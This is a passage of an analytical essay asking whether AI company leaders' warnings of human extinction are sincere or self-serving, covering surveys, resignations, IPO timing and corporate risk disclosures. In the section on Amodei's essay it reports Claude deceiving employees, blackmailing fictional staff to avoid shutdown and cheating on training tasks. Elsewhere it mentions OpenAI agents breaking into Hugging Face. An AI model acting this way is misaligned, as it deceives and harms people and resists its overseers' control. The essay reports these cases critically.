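That doesn't show that outsiders are "just as" worried as insiders, because nobody has put the same questions to a representative sample of company staff. The closest evidence is a set of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. But Palisade found its interviewees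 through its own contacts, and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

Alexander also cites Hinton and Bengio, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Bengio, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Hinton has since put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 50 per cent.

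Agreement among outsiders mainly supports the claim that the danger is real, and outsiders disagree even about that. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody could prove or disprove the predictions of doom. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps that an AI system trying to make a deadly virus would probably fail, because the work depends on getting every step, temperature and sequence right.

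The survey is weaker evidence about anyone's motives. Since so many honest and well-informed people share the worry, an honest and well-informed leader is more likely to give such a warning. But a leader who only wanted to sell shares could give it too, and the agreement of respected scientists would make that easier.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument bears more directly on motive. He found a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might kill everyone, discussed strategy for dealing with superintelligence. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worried about getting many organisations to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest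 lawyer, who proposed that OpenAI avoid an arms race by building a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO.

Hedley's proposal covers the remedy as well as the danger. It closely resembles the second and third steps of Amodei's 2026 plan, which are agreements first between companies and then between governments. Because the proposal came nine years before Anthropic's listing, Amodei can't have invented those steps to help with the listing. Embedded evaluators, the step that Kinzinger suspects would keep out small competitors, may be a newer idea.

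The case for Musk is a little weaker than Alexander makes it. He writes that Musk had no business ventures in AI when he warned of "summoning the demon" in 2014, but Musk had already invested in the AI company Vicarious. Still, that investment was small compared with the rest of his fortune, and he soon agreed to give $10 million to AI safety after attending a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico.

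Altman's 2015 blog posts show how someone can sincerely warn of a danger and still favour a remedy that suits him. He wanted governments to regulate superhuman AI, ideally with rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". OpenAI's founders counted themselves among the good guys. A leader who thinks this way will tend to see rules that help his own company as good for everybody.

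### Would the plot be foolish?

Alexander's third argument depends on what the companies could have expected to gain. If they wanted friendly rules from Washington, their timing was poor. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". During a phone call with Trump that he took on stage at a conference, Huang agreed that people had been too alarmist and said that companies could choose to pace themselves. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*. The new name probably advertises the technology's power more than most warnings do.

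Others took the warnings more seriously. The Associated Press reported that Democratic governors hurried to show concern ahead of November's congressional elections. Down To Earth's *We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans* mentions moves in California towards independent assessment of AI systems. Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. A company that expected the Democrats to win more power might have thought it worth annoying Trump. But Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share offering that its positions on regulation and safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

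Kinzinger blames much of the hostility to data centres on two years of frightening talk from the industry. If he is right, the talk has hurt the industry, but it could still have been a deliberate strategy. Companies often misjudge the public, and AI companies may not have foreseen this reaction.

### People who gave up money

The warnings from Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon are harder to explain as marketing. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public, but he couldn't have counted on that. He now leads a non-profit that warns about AI. According to Alexander, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent.

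Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its listing. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions. On X, Coxon accused both companies of racing to build systems they can't fully control, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

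Few people would give up so much money for a belief they didn't hold, although both men also gained attention and, in Kokotajlo's case, a new career. But their sacrifices show only that *they* are sincere. Amodei and Altman didn't resign, and neither gave up his shares.

The resignations count against a coordinated plot, because a company would struggle to get its staff to leave and denounce it. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Coxon also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying how powerful their systems may become, which is the opposite of hype. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, said the same week that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

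But people who leave AI companies don't all draw the same conclusion. Shoker and Khlaaf also used to work at OpenAI, and think the talk of extinction is mistaken or beside the point. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over its position on military drones, a concern closer to Shoker's than to Coxon's.

### The two stock market listings

The timing looks worst for Anthropic. It announced in June that it had filed confidentially to go public, Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for ordinary investors, which gave it a commercial reason to care what the public thought.

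However, there were other reasons to speak in September. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, hundreds of employees of AI companies had called for a slowdown the same month, and Coxon had just resigned. Either a sincere or a cynical leader would probably have written something that autumn. AI companies also raise money so often that almost any warning comes shortly before or after a funding round.

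Altman appeared to do the opposite. In an interview published the day Amodei's essay came out, he said that a listing would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and wouldn't happen until 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He also said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop. If OpenAI had been about to list, postponing would have been expensive, and therefore good evidence that he puts safety first.

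But OpenAI had been considering 2027 for months. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). So in September Altman gave up only the option of listing sooner, and he cited safety as a new reason for a delay that was already likely. Safety may have been one of his reasons all along, but the announcement is weak evidence of it.

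In November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready for a stock market listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Meanwhile it was seeking about $30 billion from private investors, so waiting to list hadn't cut it off from private funding.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO on record. The shares closed 17 per cent above that price while the Nasdaq index fell by more than 2 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. The warnings evidently didn't deter investors, but that doesn't show they attracted any. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to about $17 billion in a year, which would interest most investors regardless of the warnings.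 Some investors had valued the company at about $2 trillion in October but cut this to $1.5 trillion after seeing some of its finances, as Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reported.

### How the predictions have fared

On the whole, company leaders have exaggerated what AI will soon do less than the charge of hype implies. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. AI experts, the public and even superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) expected slower progress than occurred. Todd has some stake in this, since critics had accused him of believing the hype and he was also scoring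 his own forecasts. His results cover only forecasts of progress, so they don't show whether the leaders are right about catastrophe.

Anthropic has also admitted failures that make poor advertising. In its prospectus, it tells investors that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", including by taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. This is weak evidence of candour, because American law makes a company liable for leaving important risks out of such a document. Amodei also mentioned Anthropic's own incidents in his September essay, where he had less need to do so.

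The distraction charge fits the evidence less well. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards, they put five above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. So the experts were worried about the dangers Whittaker raises as well as those Amodei raises.

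The leaders have also spoken about some present harms. Whittaker thinks the companies' talk draws attention away from lost jobs, but Kinzinger complains that Altman has talked about lost jobs for years. Amodei gives the hacking incidents, which are also on Shoker's critics' list, as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Her point about military use is harder to answer, because none of the three steps in his plan deals directly with how armed forces use today's models.

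The evidence that AI companies are seeking regulatory capture is mixed. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests some of the companies' models, told the Associated Press that the companies aren't asking for more oversight from the agency. Instead, he said, they are promising to set their own terms for audits and choose who grades them. A company seeking capture would do this, although Stosz now works for one of the outside evaluators and may also have preferences about who does the testing. But Amodei has since proposed legislation that would make audits and embedded evaluators compulsory, and Anthropic has called for regulation for several years. The companies' lobbying on bills that are advancing is better evidence of their aims than these promises or proposals.

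On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He lost nothing by making the promise that day, but keeping it could now bring him a large and public loss, because a delayed model may send the share price down within hours. If he broke it, he would find it hard to blame the shareholders, since he and his six co-founders kept just over half of the votes.

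## Do the leaders count themselves and their own companies among the dangers?

Amodei and his co-founders kept a majority of the votes, so they will be largely responsible if Anthropic causes a disaster. They could sincerely fear AI without thinking that Anthropic might cause one, if they believe that all the danger comes from other people.

AI company leaders locate the danger in five different places, which the table illustrates with invented quotations.

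| Where the danger lies | What a leader might say | Remedy this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The technology in general | "AI could escape human control." | More research on alignment |
| Other people | "Terrorists, dictators or my careless rivals could cause a disaster." | Restrictions on those people |
| The industry's race, including his own company | "Competition is making all of us careless." | Rules that bind every company |
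| His own company | "We could cause a disaster." | Outsiders who can inspect the company and stop it |
| Himself | "I could misjudge this, or misuse the power it gives me." | Someone who can overrule or remove him |

The remedies get more unpleasant for the speaker towards the bottom of the table. A leader loses little by calling AI dangerous in general, and may gain by calling his rivals dangerous. If he says he might be the problem, people will ask why he is still in charge. But a convenient statement can be true, since some rivals may be more careless than he is.

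### Amodei's essay of January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers five dangers from AI that is cleverer than any Nobel Prize winner: AI with bad aims of its own, misuse by people who want to kill, misuse by people who want power, economic disruption, and unforeseen side effects. He discusses AI companies mainly in the part about seizing power. There he ranks the groups that worry him by severity and puts the companies fourth and last, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries that host large data centres.

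Amodei admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say. He considers AI companies a danger because they own huge data centres, know better than anyone how to use the models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people a day. They could, for example, use their products to brainwash their customers. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of what they would have to do to rule over people would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. Amodei refers to "AI companies" in the plural throughout this passage, so his warning covers the whole industry, including Anthropic, but doesn't single Anthropic out.

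He is much more specific about Anthropic's models. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it deceived employees and worked against their instructions. In another, researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Amodei adds that the other big developers' models often did so in the same test. Anthropic also told Claude not to cheat in training tasks that made cheating possible, but it cheated anyway and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person.

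He also admits in the essay, without presenting it as an admission, that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and is "substantially accelerating" its work on the next models. He adds that within a year or two the models might build their successors on their own. In September he gave the same process as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. In January he described it as a clock ticking down, although Anthropic was one of the companies driving the process.

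Amodei blames other AI companies more than his own. He accuses some of "disturbing negligence" over the sexualisation of children, which makes him doubt they would handle worse dangers properly. He says he is especially worried about "the least responsible players", who he thinks are also the loudest opponents of regulation. His main criticism of Anthropic's safety framework, made in a footnote, is that its rules have often turned out too rigid.

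### Which remedies would bind Anthropic?

Some of the remedies Amodei proposes in the essay would restrict others, such as an end to US chip sales to China and laws against mass surveillance by democratic governments. He also supports measures that would restrict Anthropic, including transparency laws in California and New York that require frontier companies to disclose their safety practices. The laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups. Anthropic helped write these laws, so they are weaker evidence of self-restraint than rules it had opposed and then accepted.

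Amodei is vaguer about what should stop a company from seizing power. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be good enough for AI companies, and that people should watch them carefully. He suggests that "there may also be value" in companies publicly promising not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. He doesn't say that Anthropic is making any of these promises, and he doesn't mention the obvious example of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors.

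Amodei comes closest to counting himself among the dangers in the promise about single individuals. At most AI companies, the chief executive, or someone working for him, is best placed to take over a large share of the computers for his own purposes. Amodei doesn't say in the essay that this includes him, but a board that took his suggestion seriously would have to apply it to him.

Two early accounts make Amodei's essay sound more self-critical than it is. Axios presented one passage as a warning that AI leaders will be tempted to play down the risks and hide alarming test results. Quartz took the essay's thesis to be that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Either may be a reasonable inference, but in the passage on what he calls "the trap", Amodei writes that there is so much money in AI that human civilisation finds it very hard to restrain it. He describes this as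 a problem for everyone, and elsewhere in the essay he says that he has always tried to tell the truth about AI.

By September he had moved further down the table and had invited embedded evaluators into Anthropic before he knew whether anyone else would.

### "No one. Honestly, no one"

Amodei is more direct about himself in interviews. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making such decisions, and gave this as one reason he had always favoured regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Three months later he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies, and that power had become concentrated "almost by accident", Fortune (2026) reported.

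He clearly includes himself among those few people. But he concedes that he lacks a mandate, which he could do while believing his judgement to be excellent. His remark about randomness may go further than he intended. If chance decides who leads the AI companies, nobody has selected the leaders for caution or honesty, and the public has no particular reason to expect more of either from them than from other executives.

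Amodei is harsher about the people he used to work for. He led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, and has said that he left because he no longer trusted its leadership. The Decoder quotes him saying it is hard to work for someone whose "motivations are not sincere" and who isn't honest. He treats a rival's character as a danger here, but doesn't discuss whether his own could be one. He had worked with OpenAI's leaders for years, so he may have had good grounds, but he also had a competing company to promote when he said this.

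### Altman on concentrated power

Altman's early remarks were about the technology. At a conference in 2015, according to TechRadar, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023) thinks he was at least partly joking, and also reports that he told StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, that the worst case was "lights out" for humanity. He blamed nobody in particular either time, though he co-founded OpenAI a few months after the 2015 remark.

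Altman has gone back and forth on whether a few companies might become too powerful. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to worry about this, but that the wide adoption of AI had reassured him (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 he was worried again, telling the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). In a post the next month, he imagined one person or company using an extraordinarily powerful AI to push its worldview on everybody else, which he thought could be "extremely dystopian" (quoted in Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026).

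In November he told another podcaster, Raj Shamani, that one of the two ways AI could go really wrong was that "one person or company or country gets way too powerful". In the same conversation he said that OpenAI had the most users, the best brand and the best technology at every level from chips to models. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* points out the tension between these statements, since OpenAI as he described it would be a leading candidate to become too powerful.

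Altman told Shamani that he disliked concentrated power, wanted everyone else to succeed, and thought the world would be better off with several AI efforts competing. Competition is a real remedy for concentration, and it also lets OpenAI keep its position. But it makes loss of control, his other great fear, harder to prevent, because companies with close rivals have more reason to hurry. A speed limit for all companies would have the opposite problem, since it could keep today's leaders ahead. Altman seems to recognise the difficulty, as he calls the course between the two dangers a "narrow middle path".

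### "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing"

Altman asked for trust at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* reports that he called the Hugging Face break-in "obviously a terrifying incident" and said people were right to fear that some AI companies could get too much power over the economy. But he said he was very confident of getting AI right, and added, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing."

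He most likely meant OpenAI by "we", though he could have meant everyone working on AI. His reasons were that it *is* the right thing and that "we know the magnitude of this". A listener can't check either reason, and a company that intended to behave badly could give both.

His request for trust doesn't strictly contradict his advice to the G7 in June that governments not cede their responsibilities to companies like his. He could believe both that OpenAI deserves trust and that it shouldn't be in sole charge. But someone who seriously thought his own company might be the one to get too much power would want people to check on it, and would have less reason to ask them to trust it, especially two months after its agents had broken into another company.

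Altman came closest to naming himself as a danger in the Carlson interview. Carlson asked whose morality ChatGPT follows, and Altman said that OpenAI consults philosophers and ethicists about the rules but that he and the board make the final decisions. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said. This is a more personal statement than most executives would make, but he was accepting responsibility for the decisions without saying that he might make terrible ones. It also raises the question of who could hold him to account. In 2023 he had said that the board could fire him.

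A month after the Carlson interview, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI deliberately taking over, according to the summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Amodei described the same kind of influence when he wrote that a company could brainwash its users, but he imagined the company doing it on purpose. Altman's version may be more awkward for OpenAI. If an AI system can shift people's opinions without anyone intending it, the company with the most users would do the most harm, however good its motives.

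### Has OpenAI ever run a 10 per cent risk?

In an interview with Fortune in September 2026, Altman counted his own company among the dangers, along with the rest of the industry. "We have not solved alignment," he said, adding that he believed no other company had either. He was also nervous about rumours that some people thought they could safely go on training because "their model is a nice guy". He named nobody, but the description fits Anthropic fairly well, as Amodei writes of training Claude to think of itself as an ethical person.

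Mint reports that he also said OpenAI had never taken a 10 per cent risk of destroying humanity by the end of the decade, and never would. Mint paraphrases him, so his own words may have been more careful. The claim matters because leaders rarely describe their own company's past conduct in terms of the odds of killing everyone.

It is very hard to test. If OpenAI had run a 10 per cent risk of destroying humanity, there would have been a 90 per cent chance of nothing happening, so the fact that everyone is still alive is only weak evidence that it didn't. By the method of comparing likelihoods described earlier, survival favours "no risk" over "a 10 per cent risk" by a ratio of only about 1.1. There is also no reliable way to calculate such a risk in advance. Altman said in the same interview that the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident surprised him. This suggests that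 OpenAI can badly misjudge what its models might do, though it doesn't show that the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10 per cent.

The claim also depends on how one adds up the risks. Suppose a company trains ten models, each with a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4 per cent, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. With an eleventh model it passes 10 per cent. The company could truthfully say that it had never taken more than a 1 per cent risk with any model. The risks of a race are even harder to assign to any one company, because a company might add to the total danger by making its rivals hurry, even if its own models were perfectly safe.

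The median answer of 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey doesn't refute Altman either, since the researchers were considering AI from every source and weren't limited to this decade. To support his claim, OpenAI would have to publish its estimate for each model and the reasoning behind it. Altman wants companies to make a safety case, an argument that a model can be controlled, before training the model. If companies published their safety cases, outsiders could at least look for mistakes in them. Outsiders can do little to check his assurance, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that "we will not put the world in harm's way".

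### Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

When Musk warned in 2014 about summoning a demon, he was talking about other people, though the comparison now fits him as well as anyone. In March 2023 he joined thousands of others in signing an open letter about the industry's race, which The Free Press recalled as calling for an immediate pause in training any system more powerful than the current version of ChatGPT. He started xAI that same year, but the pause would have mainly affected OpenAI, which already had the strongest model, and would have set back a newcomer much less. When he wrote "Dario is right" in September 2026, he endorsed an essay that treats every frontier company, including xAI, as a source of danger. But he didn't mention xAI, and those three words are weak evidence that he counts his own company among the dangers.

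Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which doesn't mention who is to blame for the danger. He went further in 2026 when he supported Amodei's proposal, because slowing the whole industry would also mean slowing Google DeepMind. Like Musk, he was agreeing with someone else's account of the danger, so it is hard to tell how much he would blame his own company.

Zuckerberg has mostly denied that AI will lead to catastrophe, and in September 2026 he opposed the calls for a slowdown. But in his 2025 letter he was cautious about which models Meta should give away, which implies that Meta could do harm by releasing the wrong one. That danger is modest compared with extinction, but Meta could cause it by itself, and the 2023 statement contains nothing as specific about any signatory's company. It would be unfair to accuse Zuckerberg of evading responsibility for a disaster he doesn't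 expect. Musk, Altman and Amodei think something terrible could happen, so they have more to explain about their own part in it.

### What is an admission worth?

When Amodei told Cooper that nobody elected him, he may have been speaking after thinking hard about his own power. He may also have just been polite, since claiming that his customers had elected him would have sounded arrogant. Or he may have been protecting himself, because a critic gains little by exposing what he has already conceded. All three could be true at once, and we can't tell which are from his words alone.

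An admission is more informative if outsiders learn something new from it, or if it comes with a remedy that would limit the speaker. Outsiders learned something new when Anthropic disclosed Claude's blackmail, because Anthropic ran the experiment and could have kept quiet about it. The invitation to embedded evaluators was a limiting remedy. Altman told Carlson nothing new when he accepted responsibility, because everyone knew who ran OpenAI, and he didn't propose to give anyone new powers over him.

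Silence is also hard to interpret. A chief executive who said he might himself be a danger to humanity would alarm his staff, customers and investors, and his lawyers would probably try to stop him. Some leaders may worry a great deal about their own judgement and never mention it in public. Even a complete collection of their speeches would show only which sources of danger they are willing to name.

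### What companies disclose formally

Executives choose their words more carefully in annual reports and share prospectuses than on podcasts. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what the world's largest listed companies disclose about AI. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900. Early in 2026 they searched the companies' websites and used an AI agent to look for more documents. They later emailed the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The final set had 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked any passage that acknowledged one of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results.

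To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise publicly that it existed or was relevant, without having to do anything about it or accept any blame. Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. The researchers estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about 8 points. The top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each. They mentioned discrimination most often (41 per cent), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35), fraud (29) and loss of privacy (26).

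Two of the risks are especially relevant to AI company leaders. One is that AI will concentrate power in whoever controls it, and the other is that developers racing each other will release unsafe systems. The 272 experts who rated the same risks in late 2025 considered both among the five most likely to cause severe harm. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged either.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are both in the sample, so neither acknowledged these risks in the documents the researchers found. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

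A company's own product can cause discrimination and loss of privacy, and AI developers readily admit to the first in their documents. But when their leaders give speeches about catastrophe, they usually describe the technology or other people as the danger. The companies are most willing to accept responsibility for the smaller harms, perhaps because regulators and courts already deal with those and investors expect to read about them.

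The study leaves out the three leaders who have warned most loudly, because their companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were not publicly listed in December 2025. The researchers kept at most 80 search results from each company's website, so they may have missed some of what a company as large as Alphabet publishes. A company can also manage a risk without mentioning it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that the bank had no influence over the results.

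Anthropic's share offering has since provided part of the answer. The draft that Anthropic (2026) filed in June was confidential, so the public couldn't yet read the risk factors section, where a company tells investors what might go wrong. In September, Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would word the risk that their client might end civilisation. The State of AI, a little-known website, argued that talking about existential risk had done Anthropic little harm and had even helped its brand, but that a prospectus was different because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there.

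Anthropic's prospectus, which came out in October, acknowledged misaligned behaviour as a danger in the company's own products. But liability encourages companies to list too many risks as well as to be honest, since investors are more likely to sue over a danger the company left out than over one that never happened. Listing the danger therefore shows that Anthropic thought it unwise to omit it, but reveals little about how likely the founders think it is.

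In January, Amodei wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, but they held 50.1 per cent of the votes in Anthropic, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. This majority protects the company from shareholders who might want it to hurry, but it also means that the other shareholders can't outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

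## Why would someone who fears the technology think it safer in his own hands?

Founders who fear AI and build it anyway usually argue that somebody will build very powerful AI regardless, so careful people should build it first. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all reasoned roughly this way, and each time they had in mind an existing company they didn't trust.

### OpenAI against Google

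Altman made this argument to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against him. He had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email was private, which makes it better evidence of Altman's motives than a speech would be. But he was trying to interest Musk, who was very rich and had already warned about AI, so he had a reason to write what Musk would like to read.

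Altman's first plan included some protection against the founders themselves. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and when it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, himself and two others. Researchers could get rich, but not from what they built, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Whoever ran the research team probably wouldn't sit on the board. (Altman later became OpenAI's chief executive and sat on its board as well.)

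OpenAI was racing DeepMind from the day it launched. That morning, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits huge counter-offers, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control, and the job of chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published its own selection of the emails while he was suing it. On 20 September two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected. They reminded Musk that he was afraid Hassabis might create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI),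 meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. They shared that fear, so they thought it a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had kept them from speaking up sooner.

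Musk had written a week earlier that his initial control would "change quickly", and that he wanted about a quarter of the influence on an eventual board of sixteen. He broke off the talks within minutes of receiving the objection, and resigned as co-chair in February 2018. The founders had applied the argument for OpenAI to one another. They all agreed that AGI would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and two of them weren't sure that Musk or Altman could be trusted with it.

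### Anthropic against OpenAI, and xAI against both

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with six colleagues. He was trying to overtake people he knew well and no longer trusted. Anthropic describes building the technology it fears as a calculated bet. It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

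Altman describes Anthropic's outlook less flatteringly. He told Politico, according to TVN24's *Szef OpenAI*, that a great deal separates the two companies. He said he understood but rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory in San Francisco should own it, prevent anything bad from happening and decide how to share the benefits. This is a rival's caricature, since Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier assumes that several companies will keep building models. It is also fairly close to the foundation Altman himself proposed in 2015, although he wanted that foundation to put AI in the hands of individuals.

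By 2023, when Musk started xAI, he distrusted both Google and OpenAI. He has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because it would happen even without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In April 2023, he told Tucker Carlson that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. In a court filing quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's lawyers said he was suing the company as a jilted backer who wanted to use its work so that xAI could "play catch-up". They were defending OpenAI against him, so their account is weak evidence of his motives.

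Sutskever also left OpenAI, in 2024, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Hassabis and Zuckerberg have needed the argument less, because DeepMind was founded before the others and Zuckerberg mostly doesn't expect a catastrophe. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies that the newcomers' founders distrusted, still train frontier models, so founders acting on this argument have so far added companies to the race without removing any.

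### When the argument holds

A newcomer can still do good by taking the lead from someone worse. Whether this outweighs the harm of another competitor depends on three quantities, and the founder's argument holds if

(chance of displacing the worse leader) × (risk removed by displacing him) > (risk added by speeding up the race).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 12 per cent if the careful founder does. He would cut the risk by 8 points if he took the lead, but he has only a 25 per cent chance of doing so, so on average he cuts it by 2 points. His entry also makes everybody hurry, which adds 3 points whoever wins. The total risk therefore rises from 20 to 21 per cent, even though he entered to reduce it.

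He would need a 37.5 per cent chance of leading to break even. If he believes he has a 40 per cent chance, he will calculate that he is making the world slightly safer and go ahead. Most founders are optimistic about their chances, which is usually a problem only for them and their investors. The founder can also be wrong about the 8 points. If the company he overtakes was in fact more careful than his own, he adds to the danger both by joining the race and by taking the lead.

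The claim that somebody will build AI anyway is strong for a single company. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, but even they estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. One American company could gain less time than that by dropping out. They call the developers' situation a collective action problem. Each company can truthfully say that it would achieve little by stopping, although all of them together could achieve a great deal. The leaders' remarks in September 2026 fit this description. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry rather than on Anthropic acting alone.

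So "it will happen anyway" may be a good reason for one founder to carry on but a bad reason for governments to let all of them do so. Founders who say it also help make it true, since every new frontier company makes it more likely that somebody will build the technology. Bengio similarly blamed the companies' own choices for the race when he spoke at the Security Council.

### How much danger can a race add?

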